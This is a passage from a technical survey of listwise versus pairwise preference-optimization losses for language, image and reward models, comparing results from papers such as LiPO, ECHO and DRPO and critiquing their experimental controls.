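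The stopping gap is the difference in average log-probability per token at which the gradient of the loss is close to zero. For a logistic loss, this happens when the scaled score difference reaches about 5. The per-token loss with $\beta = 0.12$ therefore has a stopping gap of $5/0.12$, or about 42. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, its stopping gap is $5/(0.1 \times 182)$, or about 0.3. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse, so the reference model doesn't explain why DPO avoids it.

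SimPO's low rate of degenerate samples at the usual budget is misleading, because many of its responses were strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition doesn't detect. With three times the budget and all parameters trained, SimPO collapsed on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, yet it had the highest pairwise accuracy in the table in that run, at 76%.

The 14 out of 17 figure doesn't estimate how often preference training fails in general, because it comes from a loss whose $\beta$ was mostly about a twentieth of SimPO's usual value, so it pushed unusually hard. Most of the models had also had no instruction training. When Li and colleagues instead started SimPO from a model that had already learned to imitate good responses, and used its authors' settings, no run collapsed even at three times the budget. The text still got worse with longer training. When the budget tripled, held-out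 pairwise accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, while the win rate over the starting model fell from 63% to 34%. Li and colleagues ran most settings only once but repeated the main ones.

### Ranking the rejected responses

On the driving lists, listwise training was better only at ordering the three rejected responses. Models trained on pairs ordered these correctly only 17–27% of the time, so they mostly reversed the order. Models trained with Plackett–Luce on all four responses were right 82–92% of the time. The pairwise runs compared the top response with one alternative, so their training data didn't show which rejected responses were better. Under Plackett–Luce, lower-ranked responses lose at more stages, and their probabilities fell further.

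The comparison changes the data as well as the loss. Training on all pairs and training on three responses both scored about 58%. The all-pairs score is surprisingly low if all six pairs were included, because three of them give the order among the rejected responses. On UltraFeedback the listwise advantage did not appear, and pairwise training slightly improved the order of the rejected responses. Whether a model kept this order was also unrelated to whether its text collapsed.

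### Ranking accuracy and sample quality

Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to write worse responses themselves. Li and colleagues measured quality by how often a reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the original model's on 300 held-out prompts. The rank correlation between this win rate and pairwise accuracy was −0.78 using Skywork-Reward-V2 and −0.79 using ArmoRM.

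The correlation doesn't mean that learning to rank inevitably damages writing. All 17 runs started from Llama-2-7B, and much of the correlation reflects differences between training methods. Three DPO runs and two that combined the ranking loss with a strong supervised term improved the text while raising accuracy from the original model's 60% to 63–64%. They won 64–68% of comparisons under Skywork-Reward-V2. The 11 runs with an accuracy of 67% or more won only 6–26%, and within that group accuracy had little consistent relationship with quality.

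Policies that stayed closer to ordinary text also tended to have higher win rates. Training takes probability away from some tokens, and the share of it that moved to the original model's ten most likely tokens correlated with the win rate at 0.74 for one judge and 0.87 for the other. A developer who selects checkpoints by ranking accuracy alone could therefore choose one whose text has already deteriorated.

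### Finite targets and penalties on shared shifts

IPO trains the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target, which keeps the loss from widening gaps without limit but doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely. Both outcomes in the table at the start of this section have a difference of $\log 10$, so if that were the target, IPO's loss would be zero for either. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well as DPO, and the gap that Tang and colleagues found between online and offline training also arose with IPO.

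Penalties on the overall level of response probabilities can help, but results are mixed. Li and colleagues tested three existing methods of anchoring these probabilities, including a supervised term on the best response, while training Llama-2-7B on the driving lists with three times the usual training budget. With each method, 71–81% of the displaced probability went to one rare token. Li and colleagues then combined the supervised term with penalties on the shared offset and a correction that keeps the offset from affecting the ranking loss. This prevented collapse in four models at up to three times the usual budget, and pairwise accuracy stayed at 94–96%. But on UltraFeedback, the combination gave a 65% win rate against the original model, about the same as DPO or the ranking loss with the supervised term. At six times the usual budget, one of two OLMo models still cycled through related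 words.

Diffusion LAIR, the listwise method for image models in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, gives each response its own finite target. Its penalty on squared scores makes a shared shift costly. Because the weights and target scores each sum to zero, adding $c$ to every score at the optimum raises the loss by

$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[(s_i^*+c)^2-(s_i^*)^2\right] = \lambda c^2.$$

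With $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering all the scores by 2 adds 2 to the loss. But the targets cover only the listed images, and the accompanying bound on how far the whole model can drift assumes that scores for all other images stay within a similar range.

To test the method, the researchers collected all the images for each prompt in the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset into a list and scored them with a reward model, PickScore. They then trained two versions of Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL. The next table gives the average score from a different reward model, ImageReward, on one set of test prompts, and the overall score on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, colours, numbers and positions:

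| Model | ImageReward, SD1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL | GenEval, SD1.5 | GenEval, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.165 | 0.776 | 42.4 | 55.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.354 | 1.066 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| Diffusion LAIR | 0.811 | 1.104 | 51.4 | 59.2 |

LAIR's improvement over Diffusion-DPO, a pairwise method, is large for SD1.5 and small for SDXL. LAIR also made SDXL worse at producing the right number of objects: its score fell from 42.8 to 39.7. Most of the models it was compared with were published checkpoints, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the labels and training. The tests measure the finished images, not the probabilities behind them, so they don't show whether LAIR prevents displacement.

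A second experiment, using SD1.5, kept more of the training setup constant and varied how much information LAIR received about the list. With the full PickScore values, the ImageReward score was 0.811. With only the best image identified, it was 0.780, which preserved about 95% of the improvement over the untrained model. Replacing the values with evenly spaced ranks lowered the score to 0.579, perhaps because this treats tiny and large differences in quality alike. RankDPO, a listwise method based on order, scored 0.398 when the researchers implemented it in the same framework. LAIR's loss may therefore help even without numerical ratings, but most of the benefit came from identifying the best image rather than ordering the others.

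## Do listwise losses train better generators?

Training with the Plackett–Luce loss generally produces policies about as good as those from pairwise training on the same lists. Losses that give more weight to the top of the list often produce slightly better policies, at least in small models. Many of the larger gains claimed for listwise methods come from experiments that changed the data as well as the loss.

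How a listwise method compares with DPO depends heavily on which pairs DPO trains on. If DPO uses only the best and worst of eight responses, the listwise method may do better because it also trains on the other six. Training DPO on all 28 pairs removes that advantage. Any remaining difference must come from the loss, from numerical labels that DPO doesn't use, or from how well each method was tuned.

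### The LiPO experiments

In *LiPO* (released in 2024, published at NAACL in 2025), Liu and colleagues computed their pairwise losses over every pair of responses to a prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying helpfully in a dialogue (part of HH-RLHF). For each task, they trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to imitate good responses, then sampled eight responses per prompt from it. A T5-XXL reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled each response with its average probability of winning.

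They then trained the policy on these lists with seven different losses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each policy's response beat the dataset's reference response. The judges were the T5-XXL model and PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model.

| Loss | TL;DR, T5-XXL | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, T5-XXL | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
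| Pointwise logistic | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| Lambda-weighted | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than the pairwise logistic loss on either task, and the softmax loss did much worse than both. A listwise form is therefore not enough to produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax loss suits lists in which only a few items are relevant, whereas all eight responses here were plausible. The way they built its targets may also have hurt its performance. Average win probabilities for eight responses add up to 4, so even a response that is certain to beat the other seven gets a target share of only 23%. Once the policy gives the response that share,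 the softmax loss stops pushing it higher.

The Lambda-weighted loss came first in every column, but the T5-XXL columns are weak evidence. T5-XXL labelled the training data, selected the checkpoint to evaluate from each run, and judged the results, so a policy could score well by exploiting T5-XXL's mistakes. When judged by PaLM 2, which had no part in training, the two losses have overlapping 95% intervals on TL;DR, at 65.9–68.3% for the pairwise logistic loss and 67.2–69.3% for the Lambda-weighted loss. On dialogue the intervals don't overlap, and the Lambda-weighted loss leads by 3.1 points.

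Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with T5-XXL as the policy. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the Lambda-weighted loss scored 1.4 points higher than the pairwise logistic loss on TL;DR and 1.0 higher on dialogue, with overlapping intervals on both. The clearest gain from the first experiment was two thirds smaller in this one.

Human raters also preferred the Lambda-weighted policy. They saw one response from each of three policies, rated each from 1 to 5, and chose the best:

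| Loss | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, rating | Dialogue, chosen as best | Dialogue, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 19% | 3.63 | 20% | 3.66 |
| Plackett–Luce | 16% | 3.67 | 20% | 3.66 |
| Lambda-weighted | 40% | 3.80 | 27% | 3.72 |

The remaining cases had no single winner. On summaries, raters chose the Lambda-weighted policy more often than the other two combined. The dialogue result is less decisive, since raters would have chosen each of three equally good policies about 22% of the time. The average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points on both tasks.

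### Plackett–Luce and Lambda-weighted losses in later studies

Two later studies also compared the pairwise logistic loss on all pairs with the Plackett–Luce and Lambda-weighted losses. Both used these three losses as baselines for a new method, so there was no incentive in either study to favour the Lambda-weighted one.

Zhao and colleagues combined the four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback with five from a version of Llama-3-8B. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the rest, with labels from the reward model ArmoRM. They trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on these lists. The work appeared at EMNLP 2025 as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), and the figures here come from the 2024 version.

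In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) extended the pairs in HH-RLHF to lists of eight by generating more responses. They labelled them with another reward model and trained two sizes of Qwen1.5.

The next table shows how much each loss raised or lowered the win rate relative to the pairwise logistic loss on all pairs. The judges are PaLM 2 for the first four rows, GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval prompts for the next two, and GPT-4 for the last two. None of these judges labelled the training data.

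| Policy and task | Plackett–Luce | Lambda-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| T5-large, dialogue | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| T5-XXL, dialogue | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, HH-RLHF | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, HH-RLHF | −1.1 | +6.8 |

The average difference is −0.1 points for Plackett–Luce and +2.5 for the Lambda-weighted loss. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but the Lambda-weighted loss is ahead in all eight rows.

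Zhao and colleagues also judged outputs on their own test prompts with a separate preference model, and those results weaken that pattern. The Lambda-weighted loss scored slightly below all-pairs DPO for both models, with 62.3% against 63.8% for Qwen2-0.5B and 85.1% against 85.3% for Mistral-7B.

*Beyond Pairwise* reports a conflicting result for Plackett–Luce. In its ranked-choice experiments, Plackett–Luce beat DPO trained on all pairs from the same rankings by 9 points on AlpacaEval 2. All-pairs DPO also did worse than DPO on one pair, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found with Mistral-7B. The two experiments used different models and data, and tuning can matter as much as the loss. For example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced all-pairs DPO's score on Qwen2-0.5B by 1.7 points under the preference model, about four times the lead that Zhao and colleagues' own method had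 over it at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Extra responses, top-weighting and graded labels

Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of giving DPO a list of eight, which helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The first trains on the best and worst responses only. The second compares the best response with each of the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best-vs-rest}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\log\sigma(s_1-s_j),$$

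where $s_1$ is the score of the best response. The third uses all pairs. The table gives win rates against the model from before preference training, judged by the preference model and by GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval:

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, preference model | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, preference model | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
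| DPO, best versus rest | 60.3 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Pairwise hinge, all pairs | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| Lambda-weighted | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Plackett–Luce | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| NeuralNDCG | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 |

For Mistral-7B, the extra responses mattered far more than the choice of loss. Going from one pair to best-versus-rest raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points, while the seven losses that used the whole list differed by less than 5 points. NeuralNDCG scored 13 points higher than single-pair DPO, so someone comparing only those two might have credited the gain to the listwise loss. For Qwen2-0.5B, the extra responses made little difference on AlpacaEval.

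The best-versus-rest loss matched the Lambda-weighted loss on AlpacaEval for both models, even though it is pairwise, ignores how much better one response is than another, and doesn't rank the seven losing responses. Most of the Lambda-weighted loss's advantage over all-pairs DPO on this benchmark may therefore come from concentrating on the best response, which doesn't require a listwise loss or graded labels.

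Graded labels may still help. Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of the Lambda weight separately. One variant kept the emphasis on high positions but treated all quality differences as equal, and another kept the quality differences but treated all positions alike. The full weight worked best on both tasks.

Another experiment used lists that contain only a human ranking, taken from OpenAssistant prompts with exactly three ranked responses. The ranks were converted into evenly spaced labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, which don't reflect how much better one response was than the next. If the Lambda-weighted loss still did better, top-weighting would be the likely reason. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 27.1% of comparisons, against 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. But the validation set had only 155 prompts, so its lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

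### Optimising a smooth version of NDCG

NeuralNDCG, the loss used in Permutative Preference Alignment, had the highest AlpacaEval win rate for both of Zhao and colleagues' models, but it beat the best pairwise loss by only 0.6 points for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.9 for Mistral-7B. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The next-best losses were the pairwise hinge loss for one model and best-versus-rest for the other, so the experiment doesn't show that a listwise loss was necessary for either model.

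It is also doubtful that NDCG itself causes the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that closer approximations to NDCG tended to produce worse policies. They attribute this partly to NDCG's lack of a useful gradient. They also suggest that forcing several good responses with similar labels into a strict order may make the policy less likely to produce some of them. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label had little consistent effect.

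According to the EMNLP version, losses based on NDCG improve ranking accuracy more than Bradley–Terry losses do. But better ranking accuracy does not guarantee better writing, since some policies in *ECHO* ranked almost perfectly and still wrote nonsense.

Zhou and colleagues' Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO) approximates NDCG with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that compares neighbouring items and swaps those in the wrong order. A real swap has no useful gradient, so DRPO mixes the two items instead. If neighbours have scores of 1 and 2, with the lower score first, and the steepness setting is 1, the network makes 94% of the swap, so the first position holds a score of 1.94. Eight items need eight rounds of comparisons. Multiplying the rounds together gives each response a share of every position, and the usual NDCG formula can then use the expected label at each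 position.

DRPO also replaces the implicit reward. Its score is the policy's average log-probability per token, without a reference model, plus a term that makes a better response lead by a margin. The margin grows with the difference in rank and adjusts to the scores that responses at each rank have recently had. Zhou and colleagues tested the score and the loss separately on Qwen1.5-0.5B. The alternative loss was a cross-entropy that compares the network's soft ordering with the correct order:

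| Score | Cross-entropy on the order | Smooth NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| New score | 33.1% | 42.8% |

The table shows GPT-4 win rates against the preferred response in the dataset. The new score added 4 to 5 points with either loss, so part of DRPO's lead over earlier methods doesn't come from the ranking loss. Switching from cross-entropy to smooth NDCG added more than 9 points, but both losses are listwise, so the listwise form can't explain that gain. Unlike cross-entropy, smooth NDCG uses graded labels and gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With the implicit reward, cross-entropy did worse than all-pairs DPO, which won 33.9%.

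The sorting network may matter little. PiRank, an older differentiable ranking loss, had a win rate of 26.1% with the implicit reward and 42.4% with the new score, almost the same as DRPO's. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 66.6% for PiRank with the new score and 69.1% for DRPO. The exact discount also seems unimportant, since four discount formulas gave win rates between 40.4% and 43.4%, with reported uncertainties of 4 to 5 points.

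DRPO's score is a per-token log-probability with no reference model, like the one *ECHO* used in the runs that collapsed. The losses differ, and Zhou and colleagues' win rates show no such collapse, but longer training would be a useful test of whether DRPO collapses too.

On Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2, the Lambda-weighted loss 25.3% and DRPO 26.5%. The large step is from DPO to the Lambda-weighted loss, and this comparison has no all-pairs baseline, so the extra responses may account for much of it. Zhou and colleagues did include that baseline when they trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that answers questions about images:

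| Method | MME perception | MM-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 1496.7 | 52.8% | 45.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 1548.1 | 52.6% | 46.8 |
| Lambda-weighted | 1559.3 | 54.6% | 47.2 |
| DRPO | 1581.1 | 56.2% | 48.6 |

On MME and MM-Vet, using all the pairs produced a larger gain than switching from all-pairs DPO to the Lambda-weighted loss. On MM-Bench, the changes to the loss function helped, but the extra pairs didn't.

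### Longer lists

Longer lists usually help in these offline experiments, but the benefit depends on the loss. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt on TL;DR, most losses did better with more than two, but only the Lambda-weighted loss kept improving reliably as the lists grew to eight. Zhao and colleagues found that lists longer than two produced clearly better policies and that many losses did best with eight. NeuralNDCG performed best for lists longer than four.

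The lower-ranked responses also seem useful. When Zhao and colleagues computed NeuralNDCG over only the top four positions of an eight-response list, the win rate under the preference model fell from 64.3% to 61.9%, about the level of training on lists of four. But in the ranked-choice experiments of *Beyond Pairwise*, ranking more than the top two of five responses brought no further gain. Noisier labels at the bottom of the list could explain the difference, though the gaps in both studies are small.

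For two responses, the Plackett–Luce loss is identical to DPO. Zhou and colleagues report that every listwise method beat DPO even with lists of two, and present this as an advantage of listwise training, but any gain there must come from something else, such as the method's score, its use of numerical labels or its tuning.

These experiments show what more responses per prompt can add, but they don't test whether those responses are the best use of a fixed budget. Going from two responses to eight quadruples the number that the developer has to generate and train on. With Liu and colleagues' labelling method, it also raises the number of comparisons per prompt from 1 to 28. A fair test at equal cost would compare lists of eight with pairs for four times as many prompts if generation or training costs the most, or for 28 times as many if labelling does.

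The choice among listwise losses has little effect on computing time or memory use. Zhou and colleagues timed eight ranking methods on lists of up to eight responses with Qwen1.5-0.5B. The average time to compute the loss ranged from 0.25 to 0.33 seconds, and memory use from 21 to 26 gigabytes.

All of these list-size experiments used responses collected before training. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation because the policy moves away from those responses as it trains. Generating the lists from the policy during training would avoid this mismatch, but longer lists don't always help in that setting. In the online experiments of *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, ordinary Plackett–Luce training of Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with four responses than with two.

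*Follow the Winners* (2026) applies the Plackett–Luce likelihood to reinforcement fine-tuning. Its derivation produces a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which the ranking losses used in search don't have. This penalty could matter in online training, where errors in one round of responses affect the next.

### Mixing several kinds of preference

Responses in a list can also be rated on several criteria, as in UltraFeedback, but most methods reduce these ratings to a single order. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each criterion its own target distribution over the list and trains on a weighted average of them. If the targets for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for honesty, equal weights give targets of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is the softmax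 loss with the implicit reward as the score. The λ in the method's name, λ-DPO, refers to the mixing weights, which are unrelated to Lambda weights.

Their tests measure accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The averages were:

| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
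| Qwen2-7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

Little of the gain comes from mixing criteria. On Llama 3.2-1B, training on any single criterion gave an average of 45.5% to 45.8%, so at least about three quarters of the improvement over DPO did not depend on mixing. That part of the improvement could come from extra responses, graded labels or the softmax loss, and there is no all-pairs baseline to separate them. The softmax loss is not an obvious candidate because it fell far behind all-pairs DPO in the LiPO experiments.

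The gains were also uneven. For Llama 3-8B, accuracy rose by 10 points on ARC's science questions and by 13 on WSC273, which tests whether a model can resolve ambiguous pronouns, but fell slightly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Accuracy on such questions is a limited guide to the quality of the text a model writes.

Sun and colleagues say that users could change the weights after training to get a different balance of qualities. This needs a model that receives the weights as an input. The loss is linear in the weights, so for a model that doesn't see them, training on weights drawn uniformly at random is the same on average as training on equal weights:

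$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k \mathcal{L}^{(k)}\Big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}^{(k)},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ is the loss for criterion $k$ and $m$ is the number of criteria. Such a model learns one compromise, and there is nothing left to adjust.

A further version more often draws weights that a fitted formula predicts will do well on downstream tests. It raised the average for Llama 3.2-1B from 46.2% to 46.8%. Choosing weights by their predicted test accuracy may simply fit them to the benchmarks.

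### Policies that output a ranked list

Listwise training has a more direct purpose when the policy's output is itself a ranking. A shopping assistant might answer a request with ten products in order, and the user might click on two of them. *In-context Ranking Preference Optimization* (Wu, Surana et al., 2025) trains models on this kind of feedback. The "list" is a set of items within one response, not a set of alternative responses.

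Suppose the item in position $i$ has score $s_i$ and relevance label $\psi_i$. The loss is equivalent to

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}\,\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}.$$

The fraction is close to the item's softmax share, except that the item's own term appears twice in the denominator. An item that the user ignored has a label of 0, so it adds no term of its own to the loss, but it still appears in the denominators for the relevant items. A relevant item has a weight of 1 in first place and one third in seventh place.

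Wu and colleagues report better rankings than standard DPO methods in conversational recommendation, retrieval and reordering answers to questions. Their loss adds graded relevance, position weights and competition among all the items at once, so the improvement over DPO can't be credited to any one of them. The setting does suit this kind of loss, because a few clicks in a long list are the sparse labels for which Liu and colleagues consider the softmax loss most effective. Ranking well is also much closer to writing well than it is for an ordinary policy, because a better order directly improves what the user sees.

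### Image models

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the Plackett–Luce loss to image generators in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, combines users' feedback on the images for a caption into a ranked list and trains the model to prefer each image to all those below it. Their experiments included training SDXL. They report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beat pairwise DPO baselines on visual quality and agreement with preferences, in tasks including text-to-image generation, image editing and adapting to individual users.

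The Plackett–Luce loss has neither graded labels nor deliberate top-weighting, so the remaining possible explanations for this gain are the listwise form and the additional comparisons. If one user prefers image A to B and another prefers B to C, the combined list also trains the model to prefer A to C, a comparison that nobody made. To show whether the listwise form adds anything, a pairwise baseline would need to train on all the pairs in the combined list, including A over C.

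In the Diffusion LAIR experiments in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, identifying only the best image preserved most of the improvement, which suggests that the top of the list matters more than the order of the rest.

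## Do listwise losses train better reward models and selectors?

Listwise losses have no consistent advantage for training models that score responses. When one team trained the same selector with six losses on nine datasets, the pointwise, pairwise and listwise versions picked responses of nearly equal quality. Another study reports a large advantage for a listwise loss, but most of its data came from templates and its baselines look poorly trained.

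### Six losses for the same selector

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained small models to pick the response closest to what a particular user would have written. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 64 responses, given a sample or summary of the user's history. The selector, a network with 2.8 million parameters, scored each response using the language model's internal states for the prompt, the user's profile and the response, rather than their text.

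Each response's label was its ROUGE-L similarity to the text the user wrote. ROUGE-L ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

Ma and colleagues retrained the selector with each loss while keeping the architecture, data and training budget the same. The datasets covered short texts (headlines, paper titles and tweets), long answers to questions on three subjects, and explanations of recommendations on three websites. The table gives the ROUGE-L of the top pick out of 64, averaged over the datasets in each group:

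| Loss | Short texts | Long answers | Recommendations | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 0.3224 | 0.1510 | 0.2085 | 0.2273 |
| Pairwise logistic, sampled pairs | 0.3216 | 0.1521 | 0.2095 | 0.2277 |
| Pairwise logistic, all pairs | 0.3215 | 0.1521 | 0.2095 | 0.2277 |
| Softmax (ListNet) | 0.3176 | 0.1503 | 0.2096 | 0.2258 |
| Plackett–Luce (ListMLE) | 0.3218 | 0.1525 | 0.2097 | 0.2280 |
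| Lambda-weighted (LambdaRank) | 0.3151 | 0.1507 | 0.2089 | 0.2249 |

Every loss except the Lambda-weighted one came first, or tied for first, on at least one dataset. The best and worst losses differed by about 0.011 on headlines and on tweets, and by less than 0.006 on each of the other seven datasets. Ma and colleagues trained each version only once, and they treat differences of up to 0.006 between selectors of different sizes as noise. The long-answer datasets also had only 77 to 108 test prompts each. The choice of loss therefore clearly mattered only on headlines and tweets.

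The two pairwise versions never differed by more than 0.0006, although one trained on a sample of pairs and the other on all 2,016 pairs in each list.

On headlines and tweets, the softmax and Lambda-weighted losses did worst. This is surprising for the Lambda-weighted loss, which trained the best generators in *LiPO* and should suit a task that depends only on the top pick. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues gave the listwise losses only the order of the labels, so these two losses couldn't use the graded labels they were designed for. List length may also matter. With 64 responses, the gap between the discounts for first and second place is about 220 times the gap between those for 32nd and 33rd, so a selector trained with such weights may learn little from most of the list.

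Ma and colleagues chose squared error as their default partly because it puts scores on an absolute scale. But they first standardise the labels for each prompt by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the absolute level and makes each response's target depend on the rest of its list. If three responses to one prompt have labels of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three to another have 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardising does no harm in best-of-64 selection, but the experiment therefore compares several ways of learning relative quality and doesn't test absolute scores.

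The choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, fine-tuned for each dataset with the same squared-error loss, beat the largest version of the small selector by 0.004 to 0.026. On eight of the nine datasets, this lead was larger than the gap between the best and worst losses. Training on the right task also mattered. The default selector beat the best of four general-purpose reward models by 0.010 to 0.048, although each of those models had at least 7 billion parameters. Its lead was smallest on tweets, where training it with the Lambda-weighted loss would have removed nearly all of that lead.

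ROUGE-L is only a rough measure of how well a response suits a user. The response with the highest ROUGE-L score also had the highest score on BLEU, another measure of text overlap, in 12% to 37% of lists. A difference of 0.01 in ROUGE-L may therefore mean little to a reader.

### ListNet and the quality of explanations

*Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between losses. Its reward models judged explanations of how two sentences are logically related. For example, "A man is playing guitar on stage" implies "A musician is performing", and a good explanation is that playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance.

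Each pair of sentences had five explanations, ranging from a good human one to nonsense. The table gives the results for DeBERTa-v3, a language model with 184 million parameters. The last column is the number of steps that a policy needed to converge when Bailleux and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning:

| Loss | NDCG | Rank correlation | Separation ratio | Steps to converge |
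|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 | Did not converge |
| Pairwise logistic (RankNet) | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 |
| Softmax (ListNet) | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.847 | 1,000 |

The separation ratio is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the labels. Bailleux and colleagues call a low ratio "score compression". In the guitar example, a model trained with squared error gave the best explanation 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration 0.48. A model trained with ListNet gave them 0.91 and 0.13.

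Compressed scores can be a problem in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used here. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward is higher than expected, and when rewards differ by only 0.01 or so, errors in the expected reward can hide the difference. Bailleux and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with three of the reward models and measured the quality of its explanations:

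| Reward model's loss | Quality, out of 5 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 2.9 | 34% |
| Binary classification (Bradley–Terry) | 3.2 | 18% |
| Softmax (ListNet) | 4.1 | 9% |

They do not say who rated the quality, and they give no quality results for RankNet, the stronger pairwise baseline. The policy trained with RankNet converged in 1,800 steps, compared with 3,200 for the one trained with the binary reward model. RankNet and Bradley–Terry use the same logistic loss, so that difference must come from something else, such as which pairs each model trained on.

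The data make the task unusually easy. People wrote only the best explanation in each set, and the other four came from fixed templates. Many of the "fair" explanations, for example, are "The premise supports the hypothesis." A reward model can do well by recognising the templates, without learning to judge reasoning. Four larger models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained with ListNet, ordered the explanations perfectly.

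Easy data can't explain why ListNet did better than the other losses, since they all trained on the same explanations. The baselines are a more likely reason. Bailleux and colleagues apply a softmax to the labels to get ListNet's targets, so the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{\psi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\psi_j}}, \qquad \text{which means} \quad s_i = \psi_i + c,$$

where $\psi_i$ is a response's label and $c$ is any constant. Squared error is lowest when $s_i = \psi_i$. Apart from the constant, the two losses train the scores towards the same values, so a model that fits the data well should have similar gaps between its scores under either.

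Squared error compresses the scores of a model that predicts the labels poorly, because guesses near the average reduce the loss, but it shouldn't compress them this much. If a model's scores have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels, squared error is lowest at a separation ratio of about 0.5, and this model's ratio was 0.089. Spreading its scores out by a factor of more than five would have lowered the loss without changing the order of any responses. This suggests that training stopped too early or that something else went wrong.

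The RankNet baseline has a similar problem. The labelling rules almost always put the human explanation above the nonsense, so the logistic loss should have kept widening the gap between their scores. Yet the RankNet model's scores spanned only 0.43. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means a 61% chance that the human explanation beats the nonsense.

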